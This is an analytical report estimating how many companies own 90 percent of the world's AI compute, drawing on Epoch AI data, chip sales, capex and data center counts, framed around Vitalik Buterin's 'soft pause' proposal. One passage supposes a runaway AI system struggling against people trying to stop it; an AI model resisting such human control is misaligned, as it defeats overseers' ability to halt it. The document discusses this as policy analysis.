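# How Many Companies Control 90 Percent of the World's AI Compute

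## AI compute, its owners and the 90 percent mark

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and their owners, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls these five companies the hyperscalers. The rest belongs to a longer list of owners, including CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips; SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI in February 2026; Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent; and many smaller buyers.

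The 90 percent count is the smallest number of companies that together own 90 percent of the world's AI compute. It matters mainly for proposals to slow AI development in an emergency by switching off most of the world's AI hardware, because it determines how many companies would have to agree. Getting agreement from ten companies would be a different task from getting it from two hundred.

### Chips and the H100-equivalent

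An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training and running a model. The most widely used AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon designs Trainium chips, AMD sells the Instinct line, and Huawei sells the Ascend line, mostly in China. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover chips from these five designers.

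Some AI chips can do several times the work of others, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is a data center GPU that Nvidia released in 2022. For each type of chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that each number is represented by eight zeros and ones. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but require less memory and computation, and AI developers have been moving towards them, according to Epoch AI's hardware database. "Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

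Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100. So:

1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e

Amazon's Trainium2 is a weaker chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes how Epoch AI estimates sales, gives a ratio of about 1.5 Trainium2s to one H100e, so a million of them come to roughly 670,000 H100e. A company with a million TPUv7s would look equal to one with a million Trainium2s in a table of chip counts, but it has more than three times as much compute when measured in H100e. H100e has weaknesses, chiefly that it is based on rated peak speed and ignores memory and networking, but it allows chips from different makers to be added together.

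### Stock and sales

That total was around 20 million H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure covers all the AI compute sold up to that date. A company's share of it can differ a good deal from its share of sales in a single quarter or year. Epoch AI's data has separate views for cumulative ownership and quarterly acquisitions.

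The difference matters more because the industry is growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, so new capacity doubles every nine months. If sales grow at that pace year after year, the last twelve months account for 60 percent of everything ever sold (this report's own calculation, like the others in this paragraph). Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so about three quarters of what it sold over the two years shipped in 2025. An owner's share can therefore change quickly. If a company held 20 percent of the stock a year ago and has bought only 5 percent of the chips sold since, its old chips now make up 8 percent of the larger stock and its new ones 3 percent. Its share has fallen by nearly half, to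 11 percent, even though it kept all its chips.

Any statement about shares or cuts therefore needs a date. A 90 percent cut means 90 percent of the stock on the day it begins.

The stock also differs slightly from the set of machines running on that day. Epoch AI bases its numbers mainly on the revenue of chip sellers, who book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center. The stock excludes chips still in the sellers' warehouses.

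### Owners, operators and users

The legal owner of a chip holds title to it, the operator runs it, and the user is the company whose work runs on it. Below, "owner" on its own means the company to which an estimate assigns the chips, which is usually the one that bought and runs them, regardless of who holds title.

Often one company fills every role, but Amazon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divide the roles between them. Two data center campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them in January 2026, or close to 870,000 H100e, according to an estimate by You and colleagues. Amazon designed and deployed the chips and earns revenue from renting them out, while Anthropic runs its models on them. In the ownership estimates, all of these chips belong to Amazon, even though Anthropic is by far the largest user of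 Trainium.

OpenAI is in much the same position, renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers. Meta owns a very large amount of compute but also rents from Google and CoreWeave.

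A company's own researchers can also have less compute than the company owns. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but also its search and advertising products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI (2026) cautions that a large portion is unavailable to the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions. Ownership and use differ widely, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together using just 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025.

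Legal title is the hardest of these to trace because outside investors or a data center developer may hold part of a site through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold a particular asset). Epoch AI reports such arrangements at some of xAI's data centers and expects one at Hyperion, a site Meta is building, but it still assigns the chips to the technology company. It applies no strict legal or financial test and advises against using its numbers to determine what assets are on a company's books.

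This loose definition of ownership is reasonable for counting who could switch the machines off. A laboratory that rents its chips can promise to stop using them, but the cloud company could then rent them to somebody else. An investor with a stake in the building seldom controls the machines inside. The estimates are meant to identify the company that bought the chips and runs them, and that company can turn them off.

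### The cumulative share curve

To find a 90 percent count, one lists the owners from largest to smallest and adds up their shares. The running total is the cumulative share. Plotted against the number of companies, it rises steeply and then flattens. Here is an invented example with six owners and a total of 10 million H100e.

| Owner | Compute (million H100e) | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
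| A | 4.0 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 3.0 | 30% | 70% |
| C | 0.9 | 9% | 79% |
| D | 0.8 | 8% | 87% |
| E | 0.7 | 7% | 94% |
| F | 0.6 | 6% | 100% |

The two largest companies control 70 percent of AI compute. C and D bring the total to 87 percent, and E brings it past 90, so it takes five companies to reach the 90 percent mark. Because the companies are counted from largest to smallest, none can add more than the one before it, and each further percentage point tends to require more companies than the last.

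The number of companies needed to reach 90 percent also depends on how compute is divided among the smaller owners. If the two largest companies kept their 70 percent, but the 30 points held by C, D, E and F belonged instead to sixty companies with half a point each, it would take forty of those sixty to supply the next 20 points. The count would rise from five to 42.

Now suppose an analyst knows the holdings of A and B, which total 70 percent, but knows only that the remaining 30 percent belongs to "others". The number of companies needed to reach 90 percent could be three, if a single company owns all the rest, or 42, or several hundred.

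The five hyperscalers own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so reaching 90 percent takes another 19 points from smaller owners, many of whom the estimates do not name. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the category it labels "Other". It considers neoclouds the most important group of owners after the hyperscalers, and it names CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda but says there are "at least dozens more". "Other" also includes ordinary businesses that buy their own chips, scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories, and many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments supported by governments outside the United States. Sovereign AI projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Epoch AI reports Chinese buyers as a single category, "China", which would have to be divided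 among individual companies before they could be included in a count of how many companies hold 90 percent.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

The figure goes back to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), an essay dated 5 January, answered critics of his earlier writing. The abbreviation stands for his general position that people should speed up technologies that defend and that spread power, instead of trying to halt progress. Critics concerned with AI safety had replied that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there would be no time to build the defences, and somebody would have to slow the dangerous work down.

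Buterin first proposed legal liability, mainly for those who use AI. In case liability proved too weak, he also proposed a more "muscular" measure, a standing ability to reduce the world's available compute "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". This proposal has become known as a soft pause, and Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* spread the phrase.

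His main reason is to gain time, since he argues that a year in which humanity prepares as if for war could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He also argues that the quality of AI systems has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology. A cut of 90 to 99 percent would leave 10 to 100 times less compute, which could decide whether a runaway system wins or loses a fast-moving struggle with the people trying to stop it. The cut stops short of 100 percent to spare consumer laptops and to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries against their will.

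Every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all sent it signatures each week. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties.

Buterin offers no calculation to show that a tenfold cut is enough and a fivefold cut too little. The 90 percent mark is the lower end of a rough range, and it is best read as a convenient benchmark for "nearly all". He was still using that figure in December 2025, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centers. Buterin replied that it would be better to build a pause button that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent, as Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

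Buterin's scheme would not require counting companies, because the same signatures would release every machine or none, whoever owned it. The count matters when the cut depends on an agreement that some owners sign and others do not. If the signatories switch off all their machines and nobody else switches off any, the cut equals the signatories' share of the world's AI compute, so a 90 percent cut requires signatories who hold 90 percent of it. They would need to hold more if they kept some machines running, for example for hospitals or payment systems.

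In the hypothetical example above, agreement from four owners would cut compute by 87 percent and agreement from five would cut it by 94 percent, but a 99 percent cut would require all six. If only the five hyperscalers had shut down every chip they owned at the end of 2025, 29 percent of the world's AI compute would have kept running. That is a 71 percent cut, short of Buterin's minimum of 90 percent.

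## Evidence from chip sales and company accounts

The 71 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), a dataset launched in April. Almost no company publishes a count of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly by dividing revenue by price, and then splits those chips among the buyers. The sales estimates rest largely on company accounts, while the split among buyers depends much more on analysts' estimates and on judgement.

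The dataset covers purchases from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its calculation of the hyperscalers' combined share because the data was not yet final. Sales figures extend into the autumn of 2026, but they are more informative about what the sellers shipped than about who received it.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute and reports its data center revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. These figures include a little software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware.

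Epoch AI then splits this revenue by type of chip, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, the executives said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI then divides each chip's revenue by its average price to get the number sold.

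Prices are the least certain input, because Nvidia seldom discloses them. Epoch AI estimates a price range for each chip and year from press reports and analysts' estimates. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, together known as Hopper, the 2024 range is $25,000 to $32,000. At those prices, $1 billion of revenue corresponds to about 31,000 to 40,000 chips (own calculation). For Blackwell GPUs in the common GB200 systems, the range is $33,000 to $42,000.

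One good check on the results comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell shortfall of about 15 percent matters more than the Hopper error because each Blackwell does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100. Replacing the model's numbers with Huang's would remove 0.3 million H100e of Hoppers and add about 1.15 million H100e of Blackwells, for a net increase of about 850,000 H100e (own calculation).

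Epoch AI does not resolve the difference. Its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell models than the estimate assumes, in which case the estimate misses less compute than the chip count suggests. The revenue method came within about 15 percent of Nvidia's own numbers for both generations, which is accurate enough to establish the size of the market, but it doesn't show who bought the chips.

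### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the buyers

Nvidia reports in its regulatory filings how much revenue its largest customers bring in, but does not name them. These customers may also be resellers rather than the final owners, as Epoch AI pointed out in earlier work on the same filings. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn buy chips, build them into servers and sell the servers.

Nvidia's comments to investors are more useful because they describe groups of customers and appear to include chips that reached those customers through server makers. Epoch AI collected the following statements and worked out which companies each one probably covers.

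| Quarter ending | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Companies probably covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | About 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | About 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

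The last row represents a fall, even though its figure is slightly higher, because it covers five companies and the earlier rows cover four. Nvidia's earlier figures were for large cloud providers, a group that excludes Meta because Meta has no cloud business. The figure for the quarter ending January 2026 includes Meta. Nvidia itself attributed that quarter's growth mainly to its other customers.

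These statements give the hyperscalers' combined share but not each company's share. For the split, Epoch AI used two sets of outside estimates, both now fairly old. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue in August 2024 and again in January 2025. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated in late 2024 how many Nvidia AI chips each company had bought that year: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

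To compare the two estimates, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's chip counts so that the five companies together made up 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. It then averaged the estimates and divided by 0.88, because data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the hyperscalers presumably buy no gaming cards. Microsoft's 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue becomes 21 percent of its data center revenue.

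| Buyer | Bloomberg, January 2025 (total revenue) | Omdia, 2024, rescaled (total revenue) | Epoch AI, 2024 (data center revenue) | Epoch AI, 2025 (data center revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | none | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

Two separate firms arrived at similar shares, which gives the estimates some support, though both may have relied on the same industry rumors. Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is much lower than Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. Rescaling hides this gap because it uses Omdia's numbers only for the proportions.

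The 2025 column relies more on Epoch AI's own judgement because nobody had published new shares for that year. Nvidia's sales were growing so quickly that a mistake about 2025 affects the stock far more than a mistake about earlier years. The main constraint on the estimates is Nvidia's statement that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle together accounted for about 50 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. In 2024, the first three had about 37 percent and Oracle had less than 8, so their combined share must have risen by at least five points. Epoch AI gave some of the increase to Oracle and some to Amazon and Google. For the quarter ending January 2026, it scaled all five companies down to a combined 53 percent.

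### Capital spending as a check

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. The hyperscalers report it every quarter but don't say how much goes to AI chips. Capex is most informative for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI compute.

Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion in 2025, and Meta's was $72 billion. If Meta had still accounted for only 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen, even though Meta was increasing its spending largely because of AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13 percent.

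A second capex model, which estimates chip purchases directly from total spending, gave lower estimates for 2025, about 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. Epoch AI considers these consistent with the shares it uses, which is fair given how rough the model is. However, they show that capex is too imprecise to establish a difference of two or three percentage points.

Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales is harder to estimate because analysts have studied the company less. Its capex was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's in 2025, which would suggest a share of about 6 percent. But Oracle leases its data centers and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, so Epoch AI estimated its share at 7 to 8 percent.

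Capex is an even weaker guide to how much Google and Amazon spend on Nvidia chips. Google's capex was about $90 billion in 2025, but much of that went into data centers built around its own TPUs. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of the money goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that each company accounts for 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and uses looser evidence to rule out very different shares. Press reports said that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems by January 2025, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for that year, which makes a share below 5 percent unlikely. If either company's share were 15 percent, the remaining revenue would be too small for Microsoft's and Meta's shares to be consistent with their capex.

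### The discount correction

A company that accounts for 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue may get more than 20 percent of the chips, because large buyers pay less for each one. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds do. Epoch AI corrects for this difference.

Let P be the full price of a chip, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. A hyperscaler pays P(1 − d) and everybody else pays P. The average price is then:

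h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Suppose Nvidia takes in revenue R, and one hyperscaler accounts for a share s of it. That hyperscaler bought sR / [P(1 − d)] chips. Nvidia sold R / [P(1 − hd)] chips altogether. Dividing the first number by the second gives the hyperscaler's share of the chips:

s × (1 − hd) / (1 − d)

The correction factor is (1 − hd) / (1 − d), where d is the discount. With h = 0.5, the factor is about 1.03 (0.975 / 0.95) for a 5 percent discount and about 1.06 (0.95 / 0.90) for a 10 percent discount. Microsoft's 21 percent of revenue therefore corresponds to 21.6 to 22.2 percent of the chips (own calculation).

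In this formula, h is a share of chips, while the 50 percent that Nvidia reports is a share of revenue. Using the revenue share for h makes almost no difference, because the correct factors are 1.026 and 1.053 if the hyperscalers' revenue share is exactly 50 percent (own calculation).

Epoch AI also assumes that US hyperscalers buy none of the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for China, and that they otherwise buy the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. A hyperscaler that got the newest chips early would own more compute than its share of spending suggests.

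### TPUs, Trainium and AMD

Google doesn't sell its TPUs on the open market, so estimates rely instead on revenue reported by Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Broadcom's AI chip business took in about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors made up around 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the custom processor revenue to Google.

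Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the selling price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the TPUv7, this method gives a median price of $12,000, which matches a price reported by the news site The Information, although one research firm put it at $8,000. Older TPUs cost much less, around $4,100 for the v6e. Epoch AI estimates that Google took delivery of about 2 million TPUs in 2025, which works out at an average of $6,000 each (own calculation). That average is plausible for a year in which most of the chips were still the cheaper models.

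Amazon announced on 5 February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or about 930,000 H100e. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, based partly on the size of Amazon's data centers and on guesses about what share of the chips they held. The announcement lowered the estimate by 1.1 million chips, or more than 700,000 H100e. Estimates of other hyperscalers' holdings have never been checked against a similar disclosure, and Amazon's case shows that even a careful estimate for one company can be far off.

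Estimates for Amazon are still somewhat uncertain, but less so. It deployed between 200,000 and 1 million older chips in 2024, each only about 30 percent as powerful as a Trainium2, so even 1 million would provide at most about 20 percent of the compute in its custom chips. Epoch AI left out the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, for lack of evidence.

AMD's chips matter less to the totals. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, while Microsoft bought 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI thinks a combined 80 percent for Meta and Microsoft is suspiciously high, so it treats the numbers as upper-end estimates. For 2025, it estimates Meta's share at 30 to 60 percent.

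In its estimates through 2025, Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. It omits the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so its figures for those two companies are probably a little too low. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its custom chips, but Epoch AI says both companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the one large owner whose chips can be estimated mainly from its own filings. When it was preparing to go public in March 2025, it disclosed that it was running 53,000 GPUs with 70 megawatts (MW) of power at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs with 360 MW a year later.

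The increase was 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other server equipment. Almost all the new chips must have been Hoppers, since Nvidia was selling little else at the time.

In 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity every quarter but not its number of GPUs. Capacity rose from 360 MW to 420, 470, 590 and then 850 MW. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay of five weeks to three months before the chips ran. It estimated that a B200-class GPU needs 2,080 watts and a B300-class GPU 2,258 watts. If all of the 260 MW added in the last quarter had gone to B300s, it would have powered about 115,000 of them (own calculation).

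CoreWeave had an estimated 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, or about 781,000 H100e. Including chips it had probably bought but not yet switched on, the total is 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e (90 percent confidence interval 811,000 to 866,000). Epoch AI's write-up gives the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but the totals differ by only 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100e. The available power would support something closer to 23,000 additional GPUs, so the 79,000 is probably an H100e figure mislabelled as GPUs.

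Two checks support the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Epoch AI also estimated the company's operating compute from its 850 MW, assuming the same compute per megawatt as the data center in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle equips for OpenAI. This gives 734,000 H100e. The published interval still looks narrow given that the mix of chips is a guess, but a large error is unlikely.

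CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e is about 4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The company has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for compute, those 15 own less than 57,000 H100e each on average, under 0.3 percent of the world total (own calculation). CoreWeave has an interest in the comparison, but Epoch AI also believes that no other neocloud comes close in size. After CoreWeave, it could therefore take several neoclouds to add one percentage point toward the 90 percent.

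### Holdings at the end of 2025

Google has the most AI compute by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The table gives the companies' estimated holdings and their shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. We calculated the shares from rounded holdings.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of stock | Main evidence |
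|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | Broadcom's revenue, estimated TPU prices |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Analysts' shares of Nvidia's revenue, capex |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% | Amazon's Trainium2 count, analysts' shares |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | Analysts' shares of Nvidia's revenue, capex |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Capex, one analyst estimate |
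| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% | Its own filings |

The five hyperscalers add up to about 14.25 million H100e, or 71 percent of 20 million, which matches the combined share Epoch AI calculated from the dataset. SpaceX isn't in the table because the estimate for it comes from data center capacity rather than sales. Tesla told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for AI training in September 2025, around 0.6 percent of the year-end stock.

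TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI gives an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million for them. If Google's other chips are held at about 1.2 million H100e, its total would be between 4.3 and 5.7 million, or 22 to 28 percent of the stock (own calculation). Google remains the largest owner throughout that range unless the estimate for Microsoft is also badly wrong.

A headline for a *Financial Times* report by Stephen Morris put Google's holdings at about 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. These figures must be in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips, because they add up to Google's total in H100e and Google received more than 3.8 million physical TPUs in 2024 and 2025 alone.

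Microsoft's and Meta's totals depend mostly on their shares of Nvidia's 2025 sales. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's 7 to 8 percent share came to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters, which implies that Nvidia sold about 6.7 million in that period. Nvidia shipped another 2.96 million in the fourth quarter, according to a chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, bringing the year's total to nearly 10 million. With the lower shares from the direct capex model, Microsoft's total would therefore fall by about 300,000 H100e and Meta's by 200,000 (all own calculations). Microsoft would lose about one and a half percentage points of the world total and Meta one, but both would stay in the top four.

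The five companies' combined share rose by eight points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so they must have bought more than 71 percent of everything sold in between. Yet they accounted for no more than about 60 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. The rest of the increase must have come mainly from TPUs and Trainium, which nobody else could buy and which Epoch AI counts entirely as theirs.

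### Sales and spending in 2026

That exclusivity is now ending. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU hardware from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of it during 2026. Epoch AI estimates this is about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made this year. At 2.3 H100e per chip, they amount to about 1.4 million H100e (own calculation), more than Oracle held at the end of 2025.

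Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice the compute it shipped in the second quarter, partly because the newer chips are more powerful, and about twice the 976,000 H100e that the Voronoi chart shows for Google in the fourth quarter of 2025. Some of the third quarter's chips went to Anthropic, so not all 2 million H100e should be assigned to Google, but Broadcom has not disclosed how many to subtract.

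CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom expected deliveries to Anthropic to speed up in the quarter after August. Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with another 5 gigawatts of a newer TPU in 2027, which would make Anthropic its largest customer for custom processors. OpenAI expects to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its own chip, Jalapeno, in the same year. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts that both companies were becoming hyperscalers in their own right.

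Tan has a commercial interest as a chip seller, but Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale also supports his account. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it buys some of its computing equipment directly and has it run in leased data centers. Under Epoch AI's definition of an owner, Anthropic should now count as the owner of some of the compute it uses.

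Nvidia's sales show a bigger shift away from the hyperscalers. In the quarter from August to October 2026, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Its accounts now split this revenue into two groups. Hyperscale customers brought in $60.1 billion, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises $47.5 billion, up 195 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

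The growth rates imply that the second group brought in about $16 billion of the $51 billion total a year earlier. The hyperscale share fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent over the year, even though hyperscale revenue grew by about 70 percent (own calculation).

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the older disclosures. Nvidia said that its top five customers accounted for slightly over 50 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the same five made up around 60 percent for most of 2025. A hyperscale share of 69 percent in the autumn of 2025 suggests that the new category includes more companies than those five. Reading $60.1 billion as the five hyperscalers' purchases would therefore be wrong, and comparing the new 56 percent with the old 50 percent would falsely suggest that their share has risen.

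The fall within the new category is easier to interpret, because both numbers use the same definition. Buyers outside the largest group are buying a larger share of Nvidia's chips. The effect on the 90 percent count depends on who those buyers are. If most of the growth came from CoreWeave and a few others of similar size, those companies would move up the list and the count could fall. If it came from hundreds of smaller buyers, the count would rise. Nvidia's figures don't show which happened, because they group neoclouds that spend billions with manufacturers that buy a few racks of servers.

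Klein calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX together were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, three times as much as at the start of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If spending kept growing at this pace, they would have to draw on reserves or raise money from outside.

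This spending has quickly made the 2025 ownership figures out of date. Growth in quarterly sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The designers in the Voronoi chart together sold about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025. If growth continued at 2.5-fold a year, the industry sold nearly 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, more than the entire stock at the end of 2025 (own calculation). The 71 percent figure would then cover less than half of the compute sold by the end of September 2026.

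### What accounts reveal about a single buyer

Company accounts are most useful when a company has one main business and reports a physical quantity alongside its revenue. CoreWeave does both, and Amazon's count of Trainium2 chips was almost as useful. Otherwise, accounts set upper limits on chip purchases. They show that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle can't together have bought much more than half of Nvidia's data center products in 2025, and that Meta can't have spent more on chips than its total capex.

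Those limits still leave a lot of room for error in the split between companies. If Amazon had really accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 and Google for 7 percent, Nvidia's group totals would be the same and both companies' capex would still look plausible. About 200,000 H100e would move from Google's estimate to Amazon's (own calculation). The combined share of the five would stay at 71 percent, so this kind of error matters little to how many companies it takes to reach 90 percent.

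Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take three months to start working, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then. The share of chips not yet running will be larger at a fast-growing company than at a slow-growing one.

The most serious gap in this evidence is the smaller owners. Nvidia's filings list a customer separately only if it brings in around 10 percent of revenue or more. On its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, that threshold is about $11.6 billion, enough to buy more than 200,000 Blackwell GPUs at the prices Epoch AI estimates for 2025 (own calculation). A company could spend nearly that much every quarter without appearing separately in Nvidia's accounts, and if it was privately owned, it might not publish its own accounts either. Many of the owners needed to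 get from 71 to 90 percent are far smaller, and tracing them requires evidence from outside the accounts, such as the buildings where the chips run.

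## Evidence from counting data centers

AI chips draw so much power that the data centers housing them are visible from space. Researchers can therefore estimate how many chips each company owns without sales figures. They find the data centers, work out how many chips each one can power and cool, and identify who owns the chips.

Epoch AI's data center hub is a public database of this kind. It counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, run AI chips, and share a hardware owner or operator. On 18 November 2026 the hub listed 96 sites, 76 at least partly running and 20 still under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. By the end of the month it listed 99, with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth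 with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis has a similar model based on satellite images but sells it to companies. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare the two.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, and some by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. They recognise an AI data center by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits often give the owner's name and the planned power capacity.

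The next step is to estimate IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system gives a rough measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the hub uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). Calculating the capacity from the water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

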